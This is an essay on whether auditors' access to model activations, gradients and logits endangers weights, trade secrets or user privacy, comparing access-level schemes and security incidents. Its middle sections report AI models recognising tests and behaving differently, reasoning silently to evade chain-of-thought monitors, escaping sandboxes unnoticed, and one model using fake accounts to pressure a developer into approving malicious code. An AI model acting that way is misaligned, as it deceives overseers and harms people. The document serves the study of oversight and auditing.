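# Does giving outside auditors access to a model's activations put its weights or training data at risk?

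## What an auditor can see inside a model, and what could be lost

An AI audit systematically checks an AI system or the company behind it against criteria such as a law, an industry standard or the developer's own safety claims. Companies run some audits themselves, and outsiders run others, including the nonprofit evaluators METR and Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The debate over access mostly concerns large language models, which take in text and continue it. Developers keep many of the most capable ones closed, meaning that the model stays on the company's servers and everyone else, including auditors, sends text in and gets text back.

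Many auditors want to see a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from question to answer, because some faults don't show up in the answers an auditor happens to test. Developers are reluctant to allow this. Cen and Alur (2024) write in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that any access arrangement has to balance trade secrets, security, privacy, and auditors' limited money and expertise. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people have already used ordinary APIs, the programming interfaces through which customers query models, to infer characteristics of models, extract training data and train imitations. The risk of sharing activations should therefore be judged by what it adds to the risk from API access.

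### One prompt, layer by layer

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model that anyone can download. The correct continuation, "Austin", depends on two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which in this model is a list of 2,560 numbers. The vectors then pass through 34 layers. Each layer does some arithmetic on the vectors and adds the result to them. One part of the arithmetic, attention, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the rest works on each token separately. The output depends on the **weights**, or parameters, which are about four billion numbers set during training that stay the same for every prompt.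 Anyone who has the file of weights and a suitable machine can run the model, as Zahedi and colleagues did on a laptop.

The **activations**, or hidden states, are the vectors that the layers output, and they change with the input text. Gemma produces one vector per layer for each token, which comes to about 87,000 numbers for "Dallas". People can't read these numbers directly, but researchers have ways of translating them into words. The "logit lens" applies the model's own output step to a middle layer, as if the computation had stopped there. The "Jacobian lens" first estimates how a vector at that layer usually affects the final output. Zahedi and colleagues used the Jacobian lens and found "Texas" among the five top-ranked words at the token "Dallas" from layer 6 onward. "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so an auditor who saw only the text would have no direct sign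 of it.

After the last layer the model computes a **logit** for every token in its vocabulary, a raw score for how well that token would continue the text. If *h* is the last token's final vector (after a rescaling step) and *u*(*w*) is the row of output weights that belongs to the word *w*, the logit is the product of the two:

*z*(*w*) = *u*(*w*) · *h*

A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

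*p*(*w*) = exp *z*(*w*) / Σ exp *z*(*v*), where the sum runs over every token *v*

The **log-probability** is the logarithm of *p*(*w*). "Austin" had a probability of 92%. Logits come up in disputes about copying because each one is an activation multiplied by weights, as the first formula shows, so a large collection of logits contains some information about both.

A **gradient** is a list of slopes that gives how fast a measure of the output would rise or fall if each of a set of numbers inside the model moved slightly. For example, the measure could be the logit for "Austin", and the numbers could be the 2,560 at "Dallas" in layer 21. The Jacobian, from which the lens takes its name, collects such slopes into a matrix that maps a small change at one layer to the resulting change at the top. Gradients with respect to the weights work the same way but are far bigger, with one entry for every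 weight in the model. Training uses these to adjust the weights. A developer has good reason to ask which kind is meant, because "access to gradients" can mean a few thousand numbers per query or several billion.

### What auditors do with these numbers

Logits and log-probabilities mostly save auditors from running the same prompt repeatedly. An auditor who sees only a text answer, such as "Austin", has to run the prompt many times to learn that the model would give that answer about nine times in ten. With log-probabilities, one run is enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main benefits of giving evaluators logits and log-probabilities, since the results vary less from sample to sample.

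Reading activations usually involves a **probe**, a small classifier trained to detect some property from them. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to tell lies from honest replies in four downloadable models. They first gave the probe the reply text, then added the word probabilities, and then the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. The probes had between 1,200 and 30,000 parameters, compared with tens of billions in the models under test.

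An auditor can also change activations and watch what happens. Zahedi and colleagues took the vector at "Dallas" in layer 21, removed the part of it that pointed toward "Texas" and put in a part that pointed toward "California". With *o* and *n* as the directions for the old and new word and *s* as the strength of the edit, the new vector is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *o*) *o* + *s* |*h* · *o*| *n*

Swapping part of the vector and leaving the rest unchanged changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", at 89%. Across 40 pairs of American cities, the same kind of swap produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, and random edits never did.

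The more useful result for auditing is that the swap mostly failed at the last token of the prompt. "Texas" is also readable there, from layer 23, but the swap gave the new capital in at most 8% of pairs, so the model was not computing the capital from it. These percentages come from one small model on simple questions that it already answered correctly, and they will not carry over to other systems. But it seems safe to conclude that an auditor with permission to read activations can form a hypothesis about how a model reaches its answers, and usually needs permission to change them to test it.

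Gradients help an auditor search for inputs that might make a model misbehave. A tester who has only text must guess at these inputs, and there are far too many possibilities to cover by guessing. Gradients show which small changes to an input push the output toward the fault, and a program can follow them. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples the auditor chooses, to see whether it has capabilities that its safety training normally hides. This changes the weights of a copy of the model, but the auditor does not have to see them. The developer can run the training on the auditor's examples and let the auditor query the result.

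### Using the internals and holding the weights

Zahedi and colleagues could do all this because Google had published the weights. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had studied the same Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose developer, Anthropic, has not published the weights. They built an easier-to-interpret substitute for the model from 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and found a group for Texas. When they suppressed that group in the original model and switched on the features for California, Claude also answered "Sacramento". They report that the technique gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also requires free access to the model's internals, which they had because they worked for Anthropic.

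An outside auditor of a closed model has no downloaded copy and doesn't work at the company, but the Dallas experiment requires neither. The auditor must be able to tell the machine that holds the weights and does the computation what to record and what to change. That machine can be in another building and belong to someone else.

The term "white-box access" covers both seeing a model's activations and having its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines three levels of access, using terms common in software testing. With **black-box access**, the auditor writes inputs and studies outputs. **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as sampling probabilities or some activations. **White-box access** is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune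 it. Under this definition, an auditor with white-box access can take a copy of the model.

Casper and colleagues therefore add a category, **de facto white-box access**, in which the auditor can run any process on the system indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. They list which kind of access each auditing technique needs. Everything they list for white-box access, including gradient-based attacks, the study of internal mechanisms and fine-tuning, is also possible with de facto white-box access, except copying the parameters. If that is right, an auditor loses very little when the weights stay on the developer's servers, an arrangement called structured access.

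The definition doesn't settle the security question, because it assumes that the auditor cannot copy the parameters, and a real interface may not prevent that. The model computes every activation, logit and gradient from its weights, so sharing any of these reveals some information about the weights. Experiments are needed to determine how much they reveal and whether anyone could use it.

### Access levels AL1 to AL3

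Charnock and colleagues turned black-, grey- and white-box access into packages that a developer and an evaluator could write into an agreement. Each covers access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it.

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator can query the model, including earlier snapshots from training, versions without harmlessness training and the model's written reasoning, and can switch the safety filters on and off. The developer shares basics such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards. The evaluator gets at least 20 business days.
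- **AL2** adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model samples its words, log-probabilities and the responses of the safety filters. The developer also describes its internal tests in detail. The minimum time is the same.
- **AL3** adds full access to activations, gradients and logits, with the power to change the model's internal states, and fine-tuning toward any objective the evaluator specifies. It brings full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data, and more than 20 business days.

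They match the levels to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for signatories to give "appropriate" access without defining the term. They read AL1 as current best practice, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as something beyond it. They thought AL2 was clearly within developers' reach. On AL3, they wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model.

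Charnock and colleagues define viewing activations as grey-box access but leave it out of the AL2 package, so an evaluator who negotiates by level sees no activations until AL3. AL3 is broad, but it does not include a copy of the weights.

Other authors define the levels of access differently. Cen and Alur give log-probabilities as their example of grey-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes the weights in white-box access, although its longer list of things a company might share has separate entries for "model internals" and "model weights". *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the labels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but changes what each level includes.

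| Scheme | Where activations fall | Where the weights fall |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Grey-box if limited, white-box if full | White-box; the de facto version excludes copying |
| Charnock and colleagues | Viewing is grey-box; full access is white-box and AL3 | Not listed at any level |
| Brundage and colleagues | Some patterns grey-box, full access white-box | White-box |
| Hurel and colleagues | Selected activations AL2, full access AL3 | AL3 |
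| Goyal and colleagues | A scale that runs from the last layer to the first | Not on the scale |

A security team that has read the RUSI report will take a request for AL3 as a request for the weights, but an evaluator who has read Charnock and colleagues may mean access to activations and gradients through an interface. They could disagree for a long time without either of them describing the arrangement they have in mind. It is safer to name the signal and say whether the auditor may change it or only read it, and where the weights will be.

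### Three different losses

"Leakage" covers at least three events, and they hurt different people.

**Weight exfiltration** is the unauthorised copying of the weight file. The thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. The developer loses exclusive use of a model that may have been very expensive to make. If the model is capable of serious harm, the public is also at risk, since nobody can recall the file once it has spread. Hurel and colleagues cite the case of Meta's LLaMA. Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

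**Model extraction** means reconstructing a model's parameters or behaviour from what it returns, without access to the weights file. The amount recovered varies widely. Someone who works out the width of a model's layers has learned a design secret that may interest a competitor, but doesn't have a working model. **Distillation**, the training of another model on the first one's outputs, does produce a working model, though only an imitation. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models through large-scale automated querying. This mainly harms the developer, because rivals get part of the benefit of its spending. Others may also be harmed if the imitation has dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards.

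**Recovering text** harms the people who own it or are described in it. In **training-data extraction**, someone gets a model to reveal passages it memorised in training, which may contain personal details or copyrighted writing. This can also harm the developer, because the passages show what data it used for training. In **input inversion**, someone uses activations or gradients to reconstruct the text the model was processing at the time.

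The Dallas experiments help explain why input inversion is plausible. In related prompts about countries, Zahedi and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens ranked a country first or second among all words at that country's own token, from the first layer on. The lens did much worse with words that have many meanings, but other tests showed that the information was still there, so the weakness was in the lens. Input inversion doesn't matter if the auditor wrote the prompts, because the activations can only reveal what the auditor typed. But if the auditor is studying real customers' conversations, the activations need about as much protection as the conversations do.

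People often conflate these losses when they argue about access. Hurel and colleagues, for instance, group weight exfiltration and distillation under "Model Theft". They also treat reading activations and reading weights as a single type of access, and justify its high theft rating by citing direct copying of the weights. That is a sound reason to be careful with weights, but it is little evidence about the risk from activations alone. LLaMA's spread shows what can happen when outsiders receive the weights, but an evaluator with AL3 access, as Charnock and colleagues define it, would not receive them. OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek concerned text that came through the ordinary API, so withholding activations from auditors would not have addressed it. A researcher who recovers a private sentence from activations has found a real privacy problem but is no closer to a copy of the model.

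## The case for giving auditors access to model internals

Auditors can learn a good deal by querying a model, so sharing activations or gradients is justified only if it provides a benefit that querying can't. Casper and colleagues set out the main benefits in 2024, and later advocates have mostly added to their argument. The advocates are a fairly small group. Three of Casper's 2024 co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception. Casper, who is at MIT, and two Apollo staff members also helped Brundage and colleagues write their 2026 proposal for deeper audits. Organisations like Apollo would do much of the auditing, so they have a stake in the outcome. The advocates support some of their claims with experiments and others only with argument.

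### What querying can't establish

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Testers can try only a tiny sample, so they pick prompts that seem likely to matter, and the results partly depend on their choices. Casper and colleagues cite research in which black-box methods were unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training). They also argue on logical grounds that a finite number of queries can show that a fault exists but can't guarantee that there isn't one without further assumptions.

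Their example of what internals could add is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Querying the model may reveal pandering, but if it doesn't, the auditor may have asked the wrong questions. An auditor with access to activations can also train a probe to predict the user's politics from them. If no probe can, the model probably has nothing to base the pandering on, which is much stronger evidence against pandering than queries that found none.

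Auditors probably won't often get such a neat result. The user has stated their politics in the prompt, so a capable model is likely to represent them whether or not it panders. A successful probe doesn't prove much, since a model can represent something without using it, as the Dallas experiment showed.

It is also hard to explain a model's decisions from its outputs alone. If a model rejects a loan application, an auditor with black-box access can change one detail at a time and see whether the decision changes. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which such methods failed to identify what caused a decision, and others in which someone could use them to make a harmful decision look innocent. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation tends not to match how it reached the answer. People in the European Union may have a legal right to an explanation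 when an automated decision harms them.

The best-supported claim in the 2024 paper is that access to internals allows stronger attacks, which are inputs designed to make the model fail. For image models, searching with gradients works much better than searching without them. Text is harder because a word can't change by a tiny amount, and Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box methods compete well, including prompts that people write by hand. But gradient methods find different faults, often using strings of gibberish that no human tester would think to type. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, by using gradients on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. This is good evidence that gradients are valuable, but it also means that an auditor can get some of that value without seeing inside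 the closed model.

An auditor can also attack the activations directly, changing them to try to make the model misbehave. A model that still behaves well should withstand many inputs that the auditor never tried. Most of the evidence for this comes from image models. Casper and colleagues did not measure how much any of these techniques improves an audit, but later experiments have tried to.

### Models that recognise tests

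The case has become more urgent since 2024 because models now often detect when they are being tested. In January 2026 Anthropic gave Apollo early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to test. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often speculated in its reasoning that it was in a test. Apollo therefore didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic's safety report, as quoted in *igor ivanov's shortform*. METR had a similar worry when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk assessment for the same model. It rated its agreement with the claim that Opus 4.6 can't hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain", according to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

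Evaluation awareness is a problem because it can change how a model behaves. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives direct evidence of this from an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed the passages of o3's written reasoning that speculated about a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers needed permission to edit o3's reasoning, which ordinary customers don't have, but they didn't need access to its activations.

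Access to activations matters when a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Asking the model is unreliable because the question itself hints at a test, so *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) proposes looking at internals instead. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, using probes and a tool that turns activations into words. Apollo Research reports the results as a 0.8% rate of stated awareness and a 6.5% rate of unspoken awareness. A newer Anthropic tool for translating activations found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time.

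These percentages are weaker evidence than the o3 figures, because nobody has an independent record of what a model recognised to check the readings against. A second kind of experiment, which an auditor who sees only text could not run, partly makes up for that. When Anthropic suppressed the internal directions associated with test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misaligned behaviour became more common.

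Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume in every black-box evaluation that the model knows it is being tested. It wants developers to provide activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect such awareness, and to let outside evaluators reduce that awareness if the company's own staff can. It also argues that training can hide a bad goal more easily in a model's text than in its activations. Apollo gives no measurement to support this claim, and activations would be a poor safeguard if training could hide the goal there just as easily.

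During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but in October 2026 Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because the models had noticed the test, as XenoSpectrum reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Good behaviour in a test fits both explanations. One way to tell them apart would be to suppress the models' awareness of being tested and run the test again, which requires access to activations.

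### Reading the model's written reasoning instead

A developer could reply that auditors can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning many models write out before they answer. It's in ordinary language, and a company can share it without exposing any activations. Reading it has also been the main way to catch models speculating about being tested.

However, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

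AISI used maths problems to test how much a model can work out without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that can work out this much without writing it down may omit the step an auditor cares about from its written working.

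Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when AISI tells them to, although they struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

Watching what a model does does not fully replace access to its internals. AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网 notes that the model refused in 64% of runs, which would put the rate across all runs at about 16%, and that AISI was testing a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex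 operations.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing out their steps. They conclude that chain-of-thought monitoring will become harder as models scale, though they call their measures imperfect proxies. The think tank IAPS warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that competition could also push developers toward designs with no readable reasoning at all.

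The AISI and OpenAI measurements weaken the argument that auditors who have a model's written reasoning don't need its internals. They don't show that reading activations would catch what the written reasoning misses. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

### Checking a developer's claims about its own model

Most of the evidence about unspoken test awareness comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company reported that readings of the internals connected test awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong user cheema, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed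 the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. An outsider who sees only outputs can't recompute the 43% or supply the missing estimate.

If a company bases a safety claim on activations, auditors need access to activations to check it. This accountability argument doesn't depend on internals being especially good for finding faults. Brundage and colleagues argue more broadly that companies shouldn't be "checking their own homework", and cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also wants to release it, and its safety staff may come under pressure to approve the model in time for a launch. Hiring an outside firm isn't enough by itself, because auditors who depend on a few large clients may go easy on them, as Enron's did.

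Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much an audit takes on trust. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage assessment among the first audits of this kind. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors use more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

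Access to activations through a company's interface would be a large improvement on a published percentage, because an auditor could choose the prompts, train a separate probe and see whether the company's result held up. It would not get the auditor to the top level, because they would still have to trust that the activations came from the model in question.

Based on this argument, Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. That seems fair, but a company that wanted to keep outsiders away from its activations might stop using them in its own safety assessments, which would leave both the company and outsiders knowing less about the model.

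Developers also have reasons besides theft to refuse access. Casper and colleagues point out that a deep audit may damage a company's reputation or create legal liability by exposing poor performance or careless risk management. A company that knows which outputs an auditor will test can also train the model to do well on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. In 2021, Google lobbied the European Union, claiming that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, and worry that black-box audits will become the standard simply because they came first.

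### How advocates answer the security worry

Casper and colleagues accept that leaks could expose developers' trade secrets and endanger the public. They propose keeping the weights on the developer's servers and giving auditors structured access or, if they need fuller use of the model, a secure room on the company's premises. Contracts and professional rules would bind these auditors to secrecy, as they do financial auditors. With these measures, they argue, the risk would be about the same as that of practices companies already accept. They suggest that auditors may even pose less danger than employees, because rival developers regularly try to hire employees away.

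Other industries also give outsiders access to sensitive sites and information. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues add that companies routinely show sensitive information to potential buyers and to the penetration testers they hire to break into their systems. For audits, they suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some members of the team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

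These arguments all rely on analogy, and none of these papers measured how often auditors leak secrets, in AI or elsewhere. The analogy is weaker for weights than for most secrets. Leaked accounts go out of date, and a stolen design still needs a factory, but anyone with suitable hardware can run a stolen model immediately. The analogy works better for activations, provided that nobody can turn them back into weights.

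Casper and colleagues don't assume that this proviso holds. They write that withholding the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent someone from reconstructing a model. Sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless, but someone might be able to work out the parameters from products of weights and activations, such as logits. They therefore want developers to be able to object to a particular request and have someone else decide. They describe designing an interface that is both flexible and secure as an open problem.

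The question was still open two years later. Apollo Research says that deeper access is compatible with protecting intellectual property. It expects evaluators to work in isolated environments but leaves the technical details to future research. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) describes an impasse in which evaluators need access to a model's internal computations but developers refuse it for fear of exposing trade secrets, and proposes secure hardware as the solution.

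## The case for restricting access to model internals

The strongest reason for caution is that a developer can't take back leaked weights, whereas it can repeat an audit that was too shallow. Charnock and colleagues think an outside evaluator is unlikely to leak proprietary information, but even if they are right, small risks add up over many audits. If each arrangement with an auditor had a 1% chance of ending in a leak (a figure invented for this example) and the arrangements were independent, the chance of at least one leak in 50 of them would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

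WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, appeared in 2023. Its creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, a small model that anyone could download, on data about malware. Someone who stole the weights of a far more capable model could fine-tune it the same way.

Activations don't carry this risk unless someone can use them to copy or rebuild the weights. Today's methods recover very little, but a cautious developer could argue that this is only limited reassurance, because an auditor who takes away a large set of activations will still have them when somebody invents a better way to analyse them. This argument is much weaker if the recordings stay on the developer's servers and the auditor leaves with only the results.

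### The secrets developers want to keep

Companies' public statements on outside testing are mostly about trade secrets. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. By default, they get models and information that OpenAI intends to release anyway. They get deeper access only when an evaluation needs it, and under strict security, for example to test a model that answers harmful requests. Under one contract excerpt, most confidentiality duties lapse after two years, but trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. OpenAI doesn't mention activations in the post, so it's hard to tell how sensitive it considers them.

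Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute or training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic gives this as a reason to show the material to evaluators instead of the public, so it isn't an objection to audits.

Outsiders who have seen the material agree that some of these secrets are worth protecting. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR thought that publishing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk.

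Eight months later, the secrets and the safety evidence were harder to separate. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The public may also prefer that those developers not move faster, but the redactions mean it has to take more of METR's conclusions on trust.

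A company's most valuable secrets seem to be about how it builds its models. METR (2026) sorts the data it handles into four categories by sensitivity. The most sensitive category includes information about architectures and training processes, along with release dates and internal incidents. Outputs from private models, and the credentials for using them, are one category lower.

Activations reveal a little of the architecture directly. Anyone who saw the full activations for the Dallas prompt could count Gemma's layers and the numbers in each vector. Charnock and colleagues consider a closed model's vector size sensitive intellectual property, though they also cite research that worked it out from log-probabilities alone. A competitor couldn't learn from either number how the developer chose its training data or made the training work. A company worried about trade secrets therefore has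 more reason to be careful with the documents in an AL3 package than with the activations.

### Evaluators as carriers and as targets

Few organisations can evaluate the most capable models, so rival developers often use the same ones. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models during the same exercise. Charnock and colleagues warn that such an evaluator could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one company to another. This is knowledge gained from experience, such as a sense of which approaches are worth trying. A non-disclosure agreement can stop an evaluator from handing over documents, but the evaluator will still remember what they learned and may use it without noticing.

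METR (2026) describes how it tries to keep its clients' secrets separate. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes naming a project in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen, and betting on prediction markets about topics staff may have inside knowledge about. Even a denial can reveal information, because confirming that METR doesn't have access to one model helps a listener guess which ones it does have access to.

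These rules should prevent many careless disclosures, but they can do less to stop researchers who work on one company's model and then another's from carrying over what they learned. Other kinds of access create the same problem. An evaluator may learn more that is useful to a rival from reading a company's internal test reports than from training a lie detector on its model. Knowledge of auditing methods is probably what carries over most easily from training the detector, and developers have some reason to want evaluators to share it.

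Attackers can also get in through an honest evaluator. In August 2025, according to Google researchers cited by Hurel and colleagues, attackers stole access tokens for a chatbot made by the software company Salesloft. They used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from customer databases that businesses had connected to the chatbot. Evaluators also hold credentials, and they usually have far smaller security teams than developers do.

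METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, someone found a researcher's experimental web application, whose login check had failed without anyone noticing, and got an AI agent running on it to reveal a key for using public models. The thief used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice partly because its own evaluations use models very heavily. In May, after a tip-off, METR watched attackers probe its public systems and try to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. The attackers seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to frontier models.

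METR also exposed a database by mistake during the May attacks. It was meant to hold only data from public models, but it also contained some outputs from private ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes the attackers never found it and that neither incident exposed sensitive data to them.

The incidents are good evidence that criminals target evaluators and that a competent evaluator can misplace private data. They provide little evidence about the theft of weights, since METR's account does not mention weights among the data METR holds. A similar mistake could expose activations that an evaluator stored on its own machines.

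Developers also hold information that belongs to other people. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, lists privacy as one of three main risks of outside access, alongside security and researchers' legal liability. Its example is an audit of a lending system for discrimination, which might require personal data about loan applicants. An auditor who wants to know how a chatbot treats its users faces a similar problem. The users didn't choose the auditor, and a contract that protects the developer's trade secrets may not protect the users' privacy. NTIA recommends vetting researchers and limiting and monitoring their access, rather than keeping them out.

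### The RUSI matrix

The most detailed attempt to sort these risks comes from a taskforce that RUSI convened with Google's support. It held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and Hurel and colleagues published the results in May 2026. Their report draws on 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists, government officials and staff from frontier developers. It covers only closed models, and it considers access for private evaluators but not for regulators.

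Its central matrix rates how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to seven security risks and one outcome, "weaponisation", which means using the model to do real harm. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary way to carry out the threat, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that the access meaningfully helps, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly or slightly. Four of the eight kinds of access matter most here.

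| Risk | Querying | Reading internals | Changing internals | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | N/A |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | N/A | High |
| Model manipulation | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
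| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the audit | Medium | N/A | High | N/A |

Hurel and colleagues use "capability reconstruction" to mean learning enough about a company's methods to build a similar model, not rebuilding the original model's parameters. They rate this risk as high for access to training data but only medium for reading internals, which fits METR's view of which secrets matter most.

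They consider write access, meaning permission to change a model's internals, the riskiest kind overall, and querying and access to evaluation results the least risky. Someone who can only read can leak what they see, but someone who can write may also plant a hidden trigger or remove a safeguard. Unlike a jailbreak, which ends with the session, a change to the weights lasts and affects everyone who uses that copy of the model afterwards.

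That is a good reason to keep auditors away from the copy that serves customers, but a weaker reason to block the experiments they most want to run. Hurel and colleagues group changes to activations with changes to weights and safety controls, yet swapping "Texas" for "California" in the Dallas experiment altered one computation and left Gemma's weights unchanged. Such an edit could still bypass a model's safeguards while it is active, so the high rating for bypassing safeguards may be fair. The high rating for manipulation mostly concerns lasting changes. A developer can also let auditors fine-tune a separate copy and delete it when they finish.

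Auditors can use a dangerous model without having access to its internals. Charnock and colleagues worry that a malicious evaluator could use a version without harmlessness training to help with a cyberattack. But they include such versions even in AL1, the package with the least access, because testers need them to find out what a model can do.

### What the high ratings rest on

The high theft rating for reading internals is based on direct copying of the weights, which the taskforce's matrix puts in the same category as activations. Under the taskforce's definition, activations alone would be rated "high" only if theft were significantly harder without them. A thief who can copy the weight file doesn't need activations. They might help someone trying to rebuild the weights, but the taskforce didn't rate that possibility separately.

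The classification is also uneven. Hurel and colleagues list raw activations under both querying, which they rate medium for theft, and reading internals, which they rate high. They name direct copying of the weights as a threat under both reading and writing, but rate writing only medium for theft and don't explain the difference.

The high rating for accidental exposure has better support, because METR's database mistake was very close to what the rating describes. But one example in that cell is a misconfigured cloud store that exposes a weight file, and an auditor who never receives the file can't expose it this way.

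Most of the real incidents in the report didn't involve auditors. The maker of WormGPT started from a free model, and a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2025 with stealing trade secrets was an insider. Only the LLaMA leak came after a developer gave outside researchers a model to study. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their examples aren't necessarily specific to outside evaluation and that some threats are hypothetical. They call the ratings indicative and want evaluators and developers to collect data from real audits to correct them.

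The matrix also understates the risk of reading internals, because it has no entry for recovering a user's private text from activations. A developer that relied on the matrix alone could overlook its customers' privacy while protecting its own secrets.

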